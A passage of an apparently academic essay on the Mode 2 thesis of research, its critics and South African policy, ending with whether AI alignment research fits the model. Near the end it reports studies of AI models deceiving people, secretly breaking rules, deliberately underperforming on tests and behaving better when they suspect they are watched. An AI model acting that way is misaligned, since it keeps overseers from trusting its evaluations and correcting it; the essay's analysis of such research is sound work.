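| Transdisciplinarity | Partly: doctors and statisticians cooperate but usually keep to their own parts | Partly: physicists, engineers and programmers develop shared methods, but within physics | Partly: teams combine several kinds of expertise but seldom contribute to theory |
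| Heterogeneity of sites | Yes: companies, hospitals and contract firms form a temporary team | Partly: many institutions take part, mainly universities and public laboratories, often for decades | Partly: the team is temporary, but usually comes from one firm and its client |
| Reflexivity and social accountability | Partly: ethics committees protect patients, who may have little say over the question | Little: the laboratory answers mainly to its funders | Little: the firm answers to managers, not to the workers who may lose their jobs |
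| Quality control | Broad: regulators and health services judge the results as well as scientists | Narrow: other physicists judge the results | Different: the client judges, often without any scientific review |

The drug trial scores highest and particle physics lowest, but this is weak evidence that the attributes cluster. Comparing one very applied field with one very pure field will almost always give this result, just as comparing a toddler with a basketball player would suggest that height, reading ability and income go together. The consulting case is more informative. Like the drug trial, it starts from a user's problem, but it is much less accountable to the people it affects. Its quality control is also hard to score, because in Mode 2 outside judges are supposed to join the scientists, whereas here the client has replaced them.

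The attributes of the drug trial have partly separate causes as well. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the US Congress required firms to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. After the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to wider use of ethics committees. Drug research served practical purposes before either law. Its broader quality control and accountability came from these laws, and management consulting has had none like them.

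### Mode 2 as an ideal type

The best defence of grouping the five attributes together is that Mode 2 is an ideal type, a simplified picture used to see how real cases differ from it. Max Weber, the German sociologist who made the term famous, described bureaucracy this way, with written rules, fixed salaries and officials appointed for their qualifications. No office has ever matched his description. On this view, Mode 2 can be a coherent idea even though few projects have all five attributes and most research mixes the two modes.

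This answers critics who demand perfect examples, but an ideal type still has to be clear enough for two people to agree on which of two cases is closer to it. Nowotny and colleagues describe how global accountancy firms built their new "Centres for Business Knowledge" around Mode 2, and how nurse researchers used it to resist their subordinate position to medical research. They felt they could not complain, because their own theory implied that traditional scholarly publications could not define Mode 2 authoritatively. Their attitude is modest, but researchers who use the concept need to know whether an accountancy firm's centre is close to Mode 2 or only uses the name.

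The features of an ideal type should also have some reason to belong together, so that we can predict what follows when one is missing. In Weber's bureaucracy, a fixed salary makes it easier for an official to apply the rules impartially. If officials live on fees instead, we can expect some of them to bend the rules for people who pay, and we can check whether they do.

The Mode 2 thesis implies at least one expectation of this kind. If researchers develop a technology for its users but ignore the other people it affects, they may produce something that works but that the public rejects. The resistance to genetically modified crops in Europe fits this well. The idea is useful, and one could test it by comparing technologies whose developers did and did not consult the public. But it connects only two of the attributes, application and accountability, and it implies that research without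 accountability will run into trouble, not that application brings accountability with it. It is much harder to predict what would go wrong in a project that lacked only transdisciplinarity, for example.

The defence also gives up part of the original thesis, because an ideal type cannot spread across science or become irreversible. Actual research can move closer to the type, but a proponent can show this only by measuring how close it is on each attribute, which requires the separate studies that Hessels and van Lente recommended.

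Klangboonkrong prefers not to break the concept up completely, because Mode 2 as a whole appeals to policymakers, and scientists have to respond to that appeal whether or not the concept describes their work accurately. This is a good reason to keep the five attributes together when studying how people argue about research, but it isn't a reason to believe that they occur together in the research itself.

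## Was the thesis a description or advocacy?

Policymakers could like the idea of Mode 2 even if it described research badly, and some critics thought its proponents were writing for policymakers. On this view, Gibbons and colleagues were campaigning for the change they claimed to observe.

### Performative history

Godin called this kind of writing "performative history". The term "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe things. When the chair of a meeting says "the meeting is closed", she closes it. A historian can't reform a university just by writing that universities have changed, but if ministers and vice-chancellors believe him and reorganise their institutions to keep up, his account becomes truer than when he wrote it.

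Several features of the 1994 book suit it to advocacy. Its chronology, which Godin disputed, puts Mode 1 first and has Mode 2 replacing or overtaking it. This makes people who defend disciplines look behind the times, which they would not if the two modes had always existed side by side. The book also gives the modes opposite attributes, which leaves little room for a reader who wants, say, both practical problems and strict peer review. Finally, it uses verbs such as "spreads", which describe change without identifying who causes it.

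None of this proves that they meant to persuade governments, since textbook writers simplify in much the same way. Also, a chair can close a meeting by declaring it closed, but the writer of a history has no such authority to make an account true by stating it. Whether the charge of performative history holds therefore depends on who read the book and what those readers did afterwards.

### Shinn's manifesto charge

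Terry Shinn organised a meeting with Godin in Paris in June 1998 to compare Mode 2 with the Triple Helix. His later criticism is the harshest in the debate. Shinn wrote that the 1994 book could pass for the charter of a lobby and that both books resemble political manifestos. He described a militant movement, some of whose leaders were recruiting people to create the social relations they portrayed. He added that the thesis's lack of sociological theory would be acceptable if it were read as performative discourse rather than as a research programme.

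Besides the style of the books, Shinn cited the authors' careers as evidence. Gibbons advised numerous governments, Limoges had long been a senior official in science policy in Quebec, and Nowotny had run institutes for advanced study in Budapest and Vienna. The pattern continued after Shinn wrote. By 2003 Gibbons was secretary general of the Association of Commonwealth Universities, and Nowotny chaired a board that advised the European Commission on research.

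These posts show that the authors had access to policymakers and perhaps a motive to please them. But an official who distributes research money also sees how governments steer research, and may notice a change before a sociologist does. The posts are therefore as consistent with honest observation as with lobbying. Shinn himself allowed that most ambitious projects involve some self-promotion, and added in a footnote that the authors had done serious scholarly work, such as Nowotny's book on time.

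Nowotny and colleagues' 2003 arguments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that they were lobbying for the market. They worried about governments treating research funding in "quasi-commercial" terms, which they expected to reduce diversity and creativity. They pointed out that science depends on exposing results to refutation, which is harder when the results are commercial secrets. They also complained that research assessments reward predictable results delivered on time. Shinn could not have read this in 2002, and his criticism may have helped provoke it, but lobbyists for business would have had little reason to write it.

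Shinn's article appeared in Spanish and, two months later, in English as *The Triple Helix and New Production of Knowledge: Prepackaged Thinking on Science and Technology* (Shinn 2002). In the Spanish text, he accuses only the proponents of Mode 2 of offering ready-made answers and calls the Triple Helix a serious research school, although the English subtitle seems to condemn both.

### Who read the 1994 book?

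To find out who used the thesis, Shinn searched the Social Science Citation Index and found 98 references to the 1994 book between January 1995 and June 1999. There were 8 in 1995, 16 in 1996, 15 in 1997, 30 in 1998 and 29 in the first half of 1999. They came from fields including political science, psychology and the sociology of science, and were especially common in education journals, though he gives no count for each field. Education was also the main subject of the roughly 30 web pages he found.

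The count shows that interest was growing quickly and had spread well beyond the sociology of science. It is much weaker evidence of a movement, because scholars may cite a book to attack it, as Weingart and Godin both did in those years. The count also misses most civil servants, whom a lobby would most want to reach, because they seldom publish in journals.

Shinn's own comparison shows how little citation counts reveal. He searched for references to a large set of writings on the Triple Helix and found only one, although the same school had held three international conferences and attracted considerable public and private money. This led him to doubt what citations measure, and he suggested that in the social sciences frequent citation may be a better sign of evocative language and sweeping generalisation than of careful testing. That is plausible, and Hessels and van Lente found that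 many later articles mentioned Mode 2 only in passing, which supports it. But a phrase can spread because it is catchy, even if nobody campaigned for it.

He also estimated that more than 90 per cent of the audience for Mode 2 was in the global North, compared with almost 65 per cent for the Triple Helix. The Triple Helix figure is based on attendance at conferences, one of which was in Rio de Janeiro, so the gap between the two figures may partly reflect where people could afford to travel. And one of the clearest cases of a government adopting the Mode 2 thesis is South Africa, which is outside the global North.

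### "Concept" and "project"

In their 2003 retrospect, Nowotny and colleagues wrote that Mode 2 "is not only a concept" but "also a project". This is less of an admission of advocacy than it sounds, because they explained the project as "an example of the social distribution of knowledge", which is what the thesis describes. They meant that many kinds of people, in many places, were now developing the idea of Mode 2, just as the thesis says people develop knowledge in general. Nurse researchers and accountancy firms had taken it up for their own purposes, sometimes in ways Nowotny and colleagues might not like.

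This concedes less than admitting to campaigning would, but it causes a different problem. If the spread of the idea counts as an instance of Mode 2, every new user seems to confirm the thesis, whether or not it is accurate. Astrology also has many users outside universities. Its popularity shows that people without scientific credentials produce and exchange beliefs, but not that research has changed.

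Nowotny and colleagues acknowledged that the book's admirers in ministries, management departments and newer universities had the "most to gain" from it, while researchers in established disciplines had more to lose and were the most sceptical. They compared this with the reception of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. His idea that sciences change through shifts of paradigm excited social scientists, partly because it could make their own subjects look more legitimate, while physicists resisted it most.

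The comparison with Kuhn's book, which many people consider great, shows only that a good book can have admirers with a stake in its argument. Bad books can have them too, so the comparison doesn't show that the pattern is harmless.

### Mode 2 in a South African White Paper

In 1997 South Africa's Department of Education published *Education White Paper 3*, its programme for reforming higher education after apartheid. The introduction says reform was needed to redress past inequalities, serve a new social order and meet pressing national needs. None of these reasons comes from Mode 2.

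The department argues differently in the part on research, passages of which Jansen quotes in *Mode 2 knowledge and institutional life*. It states that the research enterprise "has undergone radical change" and attributes this to the many sites of research outside higher education, to "transdisciplinary and transinstitutional research", and to the "information highway". It extends accountability beyond peer review to include industrial innovation and national development. It concludes that the research system must "keep abreast with the emerging global trends", especially research that is participatory and driven by applications.

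These few lines contain most of the five attributes, in much the same vocabulary as the 1994 book. The shared vocabulary does not prove where the policy came from, since international organisations were using some of the same words. But Jansen, an academic administrator at the University of Durban-Westville, reports that a small group of South African policy scholars adopted Gibbons's ideas and went on to shape higher education policy. He found the "unmistakeable fingerprints" of Gibbons and his colleagues on the White Paper and related documents.

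South Africans did not agree on what the thesis required, so if it was advocacy, it could support quite different programmes. According to *Neither ivory towers nor corporate universities*, competing readings of Mode 2 let it contribute to both liberal and critical ideas about reform, though it had little to offer on existing inequalities. In *Knowledge production and higher education transformation in South Africa*, Waghid argued that Mode 2 "should" supplement disciplinary knowledge to make universities more socially relevant.

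Jansen led his own university's academic restructuring in 1999 and could observe what followed. Its engineering faculty, the only one at a historically black university in the country, had few students, high failure rates and a deficit of several million rand a year. University leaders proposed a partnership with companies, based on a scheme from Warwick in England. Company employees would study while they worked, professors would teach on short contracts, and courses would run only if they attracted enough students to make their planned profit. The government recommended the scheme and helped pay for early advice.

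Most professors resisted the plan. They did not want to give up the four traditional branches of engineering, and they appealed to the national engineering council, which they expected to reject it. Jansen thought their main reason, which they seldom mentioned, was that some of them would lose their jobs. He concluded that Gibbons had underestimated how much established rules and habits determine what a university can do.

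Jansen was trying to reform the people whose resistance he described, so he was not a neutral witness, and he wrote while the scheme was still being introduced. His example is only partly Mode 2. A degree that companies pay for and help to shape has a context of application, but it need not involve new research or accountability to the wider public. The faculty's deficit also gave the university a reason to act that was unrelated to any theory of knowledge. Still, the case shows a government using the thesis to guide policy, and professors whose resistance kept that policy from taking effect automatically.

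### What advocacy does and does not prove

The thesis could be true even if Gibbons and colleagues were advocates. A doctor who campaigns against smoking is still right that it causes cancer. Her campaigning gives listeners a reason to check her evidence, but whether she is right depends on that evidence. The critics therefore need objections that would hold whatever motives Gibbons and colleagues had. There are at least three good ones, some better supported than others.

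The evidence Gibbons and colleagues chose may be sound, but it was selective. They wrote about hypersonic aircraft and computational modelling, where their account fits well. They could also have counted which institutions published research, because the Science Citation Index already existed. The Canadian figures later showed that universities remained central throughout the years when the book predicted they would begin to lose that position.

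When a field did not seem to fit the thesis, its authors sometimes widened the concept to include it. In 2003, for example, Nowotny and colleagues called the humanities the "most engaged of all disciplines", partly because they reach the public through novels and popular history, although critics might have thought them too far from practical use to count. A historian may sell thousands of copies of a biography, but her readers did not help choose the archive or decide whether she had dated a letter correctly. A large audience therefore does not by itself put her research in a context of application. This objection is well supported, and it does not depend on whether the authors had any contact with ministers.

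The philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals moved from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Gibbons did something similar when he lectured to universities. He told his audience that there are at least two modes of knowledge production, then asked what balance a curriculum should adopt and which modes deserve resources. His *Nature* article, *Science's new social contract with society*, takes the same step by using the word "contract", which implies that scientists have obligations and are not just experiencing a trend.

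The advice can be reasonable if somebody supplies the missing premise. Suppose a vice-chancellor learns that research councils now prefer applicants with industry partners. She cannot change this policy and wants her university to survive, so she has a good reason to look for partners.

A minister who controls those councils is in a different position. He cannot justify requiring partners by pointing to the trend in research, because his own decisions are part of that trend. The South African White Paper comes close to this circular reasoning when it treats "emerging global trends" as something the country must keep up with. The same sentence mentions the country's "critical national needs", which are a much better reason and would be just as good if the rest of the world were moving in the opposite direction.

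Merton gave the classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumour was false when it began, but the people who spread it can later cite the failure as proof.

Suppose officials at a research council read that research with outside partners is taking over, when 20 per cent of the council's own projects have such a partner. The council makes partners compulsory for half of its grants, and five years later the share is 60 per cent. An evaluator who cites the increase as confirmation of the Mode 2 thesis would be right that a change occurred. But the increase would show only that applicants do what is required to get money. It would not support the explanation in the 1994 book, in which surplus graduates and the demand for knowledge drive the change.

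The thesis could have made itself true, but there is little evidence that it did so on a large scale. British institutions were already writing more papers together in the 1980s, before the book appeared, so it cannot have caused that increase. In Durban, the professors resisted a plan that the government supported. To show that the thesis made itself true, somebody would have to compare funders that adopted the language of Mode 2 with similar funders that did not, and find that the research they funded diverged afterwards.

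### Political choices presented as fate

The moral step from "is" to "ought" is easier to miss when nobody seems responsible for a change. In *Regimes of Knowledge Production in Society*, Pestre (2003) argued that the contrast between the two modes is unconvincing as history and gives "too naturalistic and a-political a picture" of how science and society have changed. A naturalistic account presents a social change as if it were a natural process. Pestre accepted that the relationship between science and society had changed dramatically in recent decades, but he objected to the naturalistic account because people had made political and social choices and could have made others.

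The proponents' own account of the changing research environment supports him. Ministries and research councils chose to steer research, and funding councils chose to grade it. Even the surplus of graduates exists because governments decided to pay for many more university places. Describing all of this as research "being transformed" makes it difficult to ask who transformed it or what the alternatives were.

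Nowotny and colleagues conceded more than it may seem when they admitted that they had neglected power. In 2003 they explained carefully who stood to gain from the thesis, but it matters more who stood to gain from the changes it described. When a university claims the patents on its staff's inventions, for instance, the money may go to the inventor, her department or the central administration, and the people who write the rules can favour themselves. We can't tell which of them gained just from knowing that the research took place in a context of application.

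Pestre's objection has a limit, because a choice can still be very hard to avoid. A country that stopped assessing research or seeking industrial partners might lose scientists and companies to its neighbours. Nowotny and colleagues also point out that universities took audit into their own management, so abolishing the official assessments would not necessarily end it. People made the current arrangements and can change them, but often no single government or university could do so without losing a good deal. That claim is much weaker than "irreversible", and it leaves room for argument about whether the change would be worth the loss.

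### The critics' own interests

Nowotny and colleagues wrote that researchers in established disciplines feared for the quality of science and for their own autonomy, and some probably did. If a proponent's government post is a reason for suspicion, so is the permanent chair of a professor who defends the university, but neither position shows that the person holding it is wrong.

The suspicion that critics of the thesis were protecting the disciplines does not fit the main critics especially well. Weingart directed the Centre for Interdisciplinary Research at the University of Bielefeld from 1989 to 1994, a job that someone determined to protect the disciplines would be unlikely to take. The sociology of science is a small field that borrows from history, philosophy and statistics, so its members are not obvious defenders of the old hierarchy. Critics who objected that Mode 2 was not new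 were also rejecting the claim by Gibbons and colleagues that disciplinary science had a long and dignified past.

The critics do less well when one applies the same three objections to them. Shinn was selective in his citations. Of the five works he cited as systematic tests of the thesis, one was his own 1999 article and two were by Godin, who organised the Paris meeting with him. He also treated the rival school, the Triple Helix, more gently. He reported that its supporters sometimes urged business leaders, university administrators and politicians to rethink their policies, and that NATO and the European Commission had become involved in their work. Yet he called them a judicious team of experts and the proponents of Mode 2 a lobby. The difference that mattered to him was that the Triple Helix had produced case studies. This is a fair reason to prefer it, but it has no bearing on who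 was an advocate.

At one point Shinn also came close to rejecting the thesis because of where it might lead. He wondered whether erasing the boundaries between science, industry and politics would prepare the way for a merged social order that a totalitarian force could easily control. That danger would be a strong reason not to erase the boundaries, but it isn't evidence about whether they have already disappeared.

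Descriptions of Mode 1 may also have helped to bring it about. Pestre (1997) argued in *La production des savoirs entre académies et marché* that the two modes had existed together for centuries. He argued that scientists had often worked with markets and states, and that the picture of an independent, disciplinary science served mainly to hide those ties and to set a cultural norm. If so, the defenders of pure science would have done long before 1994 what Godin accused Gibbons and colleagues of doing. They would have described science as independent, persuaded governments to fund it on that basis, and so made some of it more independent than it had been. Experts in Klangboonkrong's study continued this practice when they told the British parliament that only peer review could select good projects in advance, since a government that believed them would leave the selection to their peers.

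## Does alignment research have the five attributes?

Neither alignment researchers nor the scholars who study them seem to have called the field Mode 2 in print, so the label is still a hypothesis. The closest uses of the term are about AI research as a whole. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), for example, discusses it in Mode 2 terms but accepts the critics' point that there is too little evidence to speak of a paradigm shift.

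Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to LLMs*, scored papers on all five attributes. They studied 7,106 researchers who had published on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They compared one of each researcher's LLM papers with the most similar paper that person had written between 2018 and 2022, using a language model to classify both abstracts as Mode 1 or Mode 2 on each attribute. Among researchers outside computer science, the share of papers classed as transdisciplinary rose from 15 to 32 per cent, and as socially accountable from 59 to 68 per cent. Only 16 per cent of their newer papers had Mode 2 quality control, so at most 16 per cent could have had all five attributes.

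The quality control scores are hard to trust because abstracts seldom mention who judged the work. Xu and colleagues scored a paper about gender stereotypes in language models as having been reviewed by people outside academia, but the abstract they quote only reports findings and calls for careful testing. Also, most of the researchers were probably not working on alignment, since the largest group outside computer science came from medicine.

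Some writers have described work on AI safety or governance as transdisciplinary. Aliman et al. (2020) used the term for their own analysis of AI safety because it added ideas from psychology to a classification based on cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute's *Silo Busting in AI Research* (2016) applies the phrase "transdisciplinary cooperation" to a project on governing AI internationally. The project came out of a workshop whose organisers later held another on value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable values.

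The other candidate label is "post-normal", which Funtowicz, in *A quick guide to post-normal science*, applies to urgent policy decisions with high stakes. Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* calls AI a perfect example, but it is about AI policy, not alignment research. Navaie (2026) does write about alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, he argues that researchers have to show that a dangerous behaviour will not occur, which is much harder than showing that a system usually performs well. He therefore proposes a code under which outsiders would audit and attack safety claims, and calls this a post-normal approach. He recommends the code because he thinks the field does not yet work that way, so his use of the label is not evidence that alignment research is already post-normal.

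### Present products and future dangers

Much alignment research has a context of application. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly treat alignment as a practical engineering problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. This can stop a chatbot from insulting its users, and it also makes the product pleasant enough to sell. *Toward safety case inspired basic research* classes such methods as applied safety research, which aims at immediate solutions that may not work in other settings.

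*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic, Dai, who objects that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". If that is true, it is also evidence for this attribute, because the problem, the method and the use then take shape together in a company with customers.

Other alignment research has no present user. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, the AI company Anthropic says its Alignment Science team wants to prevent future AI systems from causing catastrophes, such as mass loss of life, in a world that AI will already have "radically transformed". These systems do not exist yet, so researchers have to experiment on today's models and hope that the results carry over.

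Engineers working on hypersonic aircraft also had to do without realistic tests, but they knew roughly what the aircraft was for. The 2001 book's "context of implication" describes this kind of alignment research better. In the book, anticipating unknown consequences was an addition to research with a practical use, whereas for Anthropic's team it is the purpose. Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research is of this kind and how much improves current products.

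### Companies, non-profits and governments

Heterogeneity of sites is easier to find. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from selected companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| | Universities | Companies | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 438 | 255 | 37% |
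| All generative AI | 3,140 | 1,272 | 29% |

Companies therefore wrote a larger share of the safety papers than of all generative AI papers, and far more than their usual share of published science. Their safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing and evaluating models. But these shares cover only a selected group within the field, and the table has no column for non-profits or government institutes.

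A count of staff includes more kinds of employer. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, lists 67 active organisations with about 600 full-time technical safety staff. The number for each organisation is what the post calls an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Readers found that one organisation was listed twice, and one reader thought the figure of 30 for Google DeepMind should be above 40. The post also estimates that technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year. This is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that each organisation has had its present size since the year it was founded, which overstates the size of the early field. The post does not give separate figures for companies, universities, non-profits and governments.

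Alignment researchers clearly work for a variety of employers. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected AI safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they searched the output of 35 groups, including companies such as OpenAI, non-profits such as Redwood Research, several university centres and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes research as a core function of such government institutes, which employ their own researchers, fund others and work with companies and universities.

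These places are linked, as the Mode 2 thesis would predict. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the connections of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. People who move between organisations take unpublished knowledge with them, much as Gibbons and colleagues described.

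An article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, gives money and access as the main reasons safety research is moving out of universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and companies let few outsiders see inside their best systems. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Non-profits can move faster than universities, but they depend heavily on donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of this small circle of donors and non-profits more credible.

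### Do different employers mean different disciplines?

A team with members from a company, a non-profit and a government institute may look transdisciplinary even if they all have degrees in computer science. *Knowledge Integration and Diffusion* (2014) quotes a definition of Mode 2 that helps to separate differences in organisation from differences in discipline. It distinguishes five kinds of distance between researchers: cognitive, organisational, social, institutional and geographical. Researchers who work together are close in Mode 1 and distant in Mode 2.

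Alignment research fits this definition only in part. Organisational distance is often large, and so is institutional distance, since a company and a charity work under different rules and incentives. Geographical distance is often small, because much of the field works in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Social distance is small too. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends in the same office or at a leading AI company. Ahmed and colleagues likewise argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice and its own ways of producing knowledge.

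Cognitive distance matters most for transdisciplinarity, but the evidence on it is poor. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that writers often call value alignment an interdisciplinary challenge and have drawn on many subjects. It identifies difficulty translating ideas between fields as the main barrier. *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (2024) states that computer scientists do most alignment work, but gives no figures. Both papers could be right, since a computer scientist can borrow an idea from psychology without working with a psychologist.

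People who study the same models are also divided. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes a split between researchers who study what models do and those who study what happens inside them, with little communication between the two groups. If they don't yet share a framework with each other, most of them probably don't share one with lawyers or philosophers.

The largest study of collaboration is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They compared AI safety, which includes most alignment research, with AI ethics, which covers issues like fairness and harm from existing systems. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords: 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations on papers stayed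 within safety or within ethics.

Roytburg and Miller interpret this as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side, but their definitions rule that out. An author counts as purely safety only if all their papers count as safety, and the same goes for ethics, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. Since about 17 per cent of the collaborations were between the two sides, they must have assigned authors with mixed records to one side or the other. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used both kinds of terms. The figure therefore shows that people tend to write with others who have similar interests, but not that safety and ethics are two closed communities.

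Roytburg and Miller also compared the real network with versions in which they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides in the real network and 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people has nothing to do with safety and ethics. The better evidence for a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

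Even a perfect measure of this divide would not show how much researchers from different disciplines work together. All twelve conferences belong to computing or to its border with ethics. A paper by two computer scientists would count as bridging the divide if one was interested in deception and the other in fairness, while a safety paper by a philosopher and an engineer would not. None of these studies recorded what alignment researchers had trained in, though this would be fairly simple to do for a few hundred papers.

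Transdisciplinary alignment research is possible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) sets out a field that would design AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. For example, lawyers and engineers might train a model to interpret a vague instruction as a judge interprets a vague statute. If the training method depended on a theory of interpretation that the team had to revise to make the training work, nobody could separate the legal contribution from the computer science. Such work would meet the 1994 book's strict definition of transdisciplinarity. But one promising field does not show that such work is common, and the presence of both a company and a university address on a paper is not evidence of transdisciplinary work.

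### Accountable to whom?

Alignment researchers think about the consequences of technology more than most scientists do, since preventing bad consequences is their job. In this sense the field is highly reflexive. But reflexivity in the 1994 book also includes giving concerned groups outside the field a say in its agenda.

There is less sign that alignment researchers, however sincere their concern for humanity, ask the public what to study. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* criticises companies for presenting alignment as a benefit to humanity while ignoring how much people differ. It also quotes Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community had settled on "a narrow set of technical solutions" in its proposals and did not engage with work from outside its disciplines.

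In one attempt to consult the public, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. The participants influenced the values that the model learned, but they did not decide which alignment problems were worth studying, and the experiment gave them no lasting right to be consulted.

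The most important recent promises concern inspection. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged to match it.

If the companies keep these promises, outside evaluators will be able to check their safety claims up close, which would make the companies more accountable. However, the promises are only a few weeks old, and inspectors have a different job from the outsiders in the Mode 2 thesis. The evaluators would check models and the companies' conduct, but might have no influence over the research agenda. They may also come from organisations like METR, whose staff have much the same background as the people they would inspect.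 A mixed group of nurses, teachers and trade unionists would know less about the models but would be more likely to raise concerns that the researchers had not thought of.

Alignment researchers reflect a great deal on what their work may lead to, but they answer mainly to employers, donors and one another. The field therefore has reflexivity without much of the social accountability that the 1994 book grouped with it.

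### New places to publish, familiar judges

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, no peer-reviewed conference is devoted entirely to AI safety. They took 383 of their 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, most of it peer-reviewed, and the other 1,397 from the websites of research groups and individuals. They left out blog posts, though they note that researchers often discuss the latest work there and in preprints (papers posted online before any peer review).

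The field still uses peer review. Many of the papers on those websites also appeared at general machine learning conferences, and Roytburg and Miller found thousands of safety papers in conference proceedings. But peer review often comes late, and by then the people who matter to an author have usually read the preprint. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

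Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site connected to it. Readers reply within days, often in detail. The forum is a new venue for scientific debate, and it is run by a web community rather than an academic discipline, but it chooses members much as Mode 1 science chooses peers, by their earlier contributions. Applicants have to earn the trust of existing members, usually by writing good work on alignment, and a job in the field is not enough.

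At companies, staff who are not researchers also judge papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. The 1994 book did expect reviewers to ask whether the public would accept a result, but it presumably did not mean that they should withhold the result from the public.

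A better example of broader quality control is the system card, a report that a company publishes with a new model on its abilities and its behaviour in tests. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found that it deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published this advice and reported that it had since changed the model. Apollo was judging whether the model was fit for use, a practical question that a journal's referees would not normally face. But Anthropic chose the testers and wrote the report.

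The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research survey that experts prepared for governments, had a wider range of reviewers. They included 19 civil society organisations, such as the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and 14 companies. However, they commented on a summary of existing research, so their involvement does not show that such groups help to judge individual studies.

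Navaie looked for outside checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an attempt by outsiders to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. He scored the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. He also audited eight well-known papers and wrote that independent verification scored "near zero" in every group, but his scores for it average about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. Outside checking seems to be uncommon, though perhaps less rare than he suggests.

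### Two alignment projects compared

Two projects from opposite ends of the field show how much the scores can vary. In September 2025, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because scheming is hard to observe directly, the researchers measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written set of principles against such behaviour before acting.

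They then tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often noted in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models' suspicion that they were being watched.

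*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, is pure mathematics from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. It has no good way to represent someone who is 10 per cent sure that a distant digit of pi is a 7, since the digit follows from the definition of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. They require prices that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could exploit to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If a simple rule could identify many true statements whose prices stayed at 50 cents, a trader could use it to keep buying and profit without limit, so the prices must rise towards a dollar.

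Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set such prices, but theirs is much too slow for practical use. The institute cared about the problem because a machine that reasons about its own future decisions is also uncertain about the results of calculations it has not yet done.

| Attribute | The field | Anti-scheming study | *Logical Induction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of application | Present in work on current products, weaker in work on future systems | Yes: it changed models that were already on sale, though mainly to study a future danger | No: nobody can use the method yet |
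| Transdisciplinarity | Unmeasured, with signs that computer science dominates | Weak: the methods come from machine learning | Weak: it joins logic, probability and the theory of computation, all of them mathematical |
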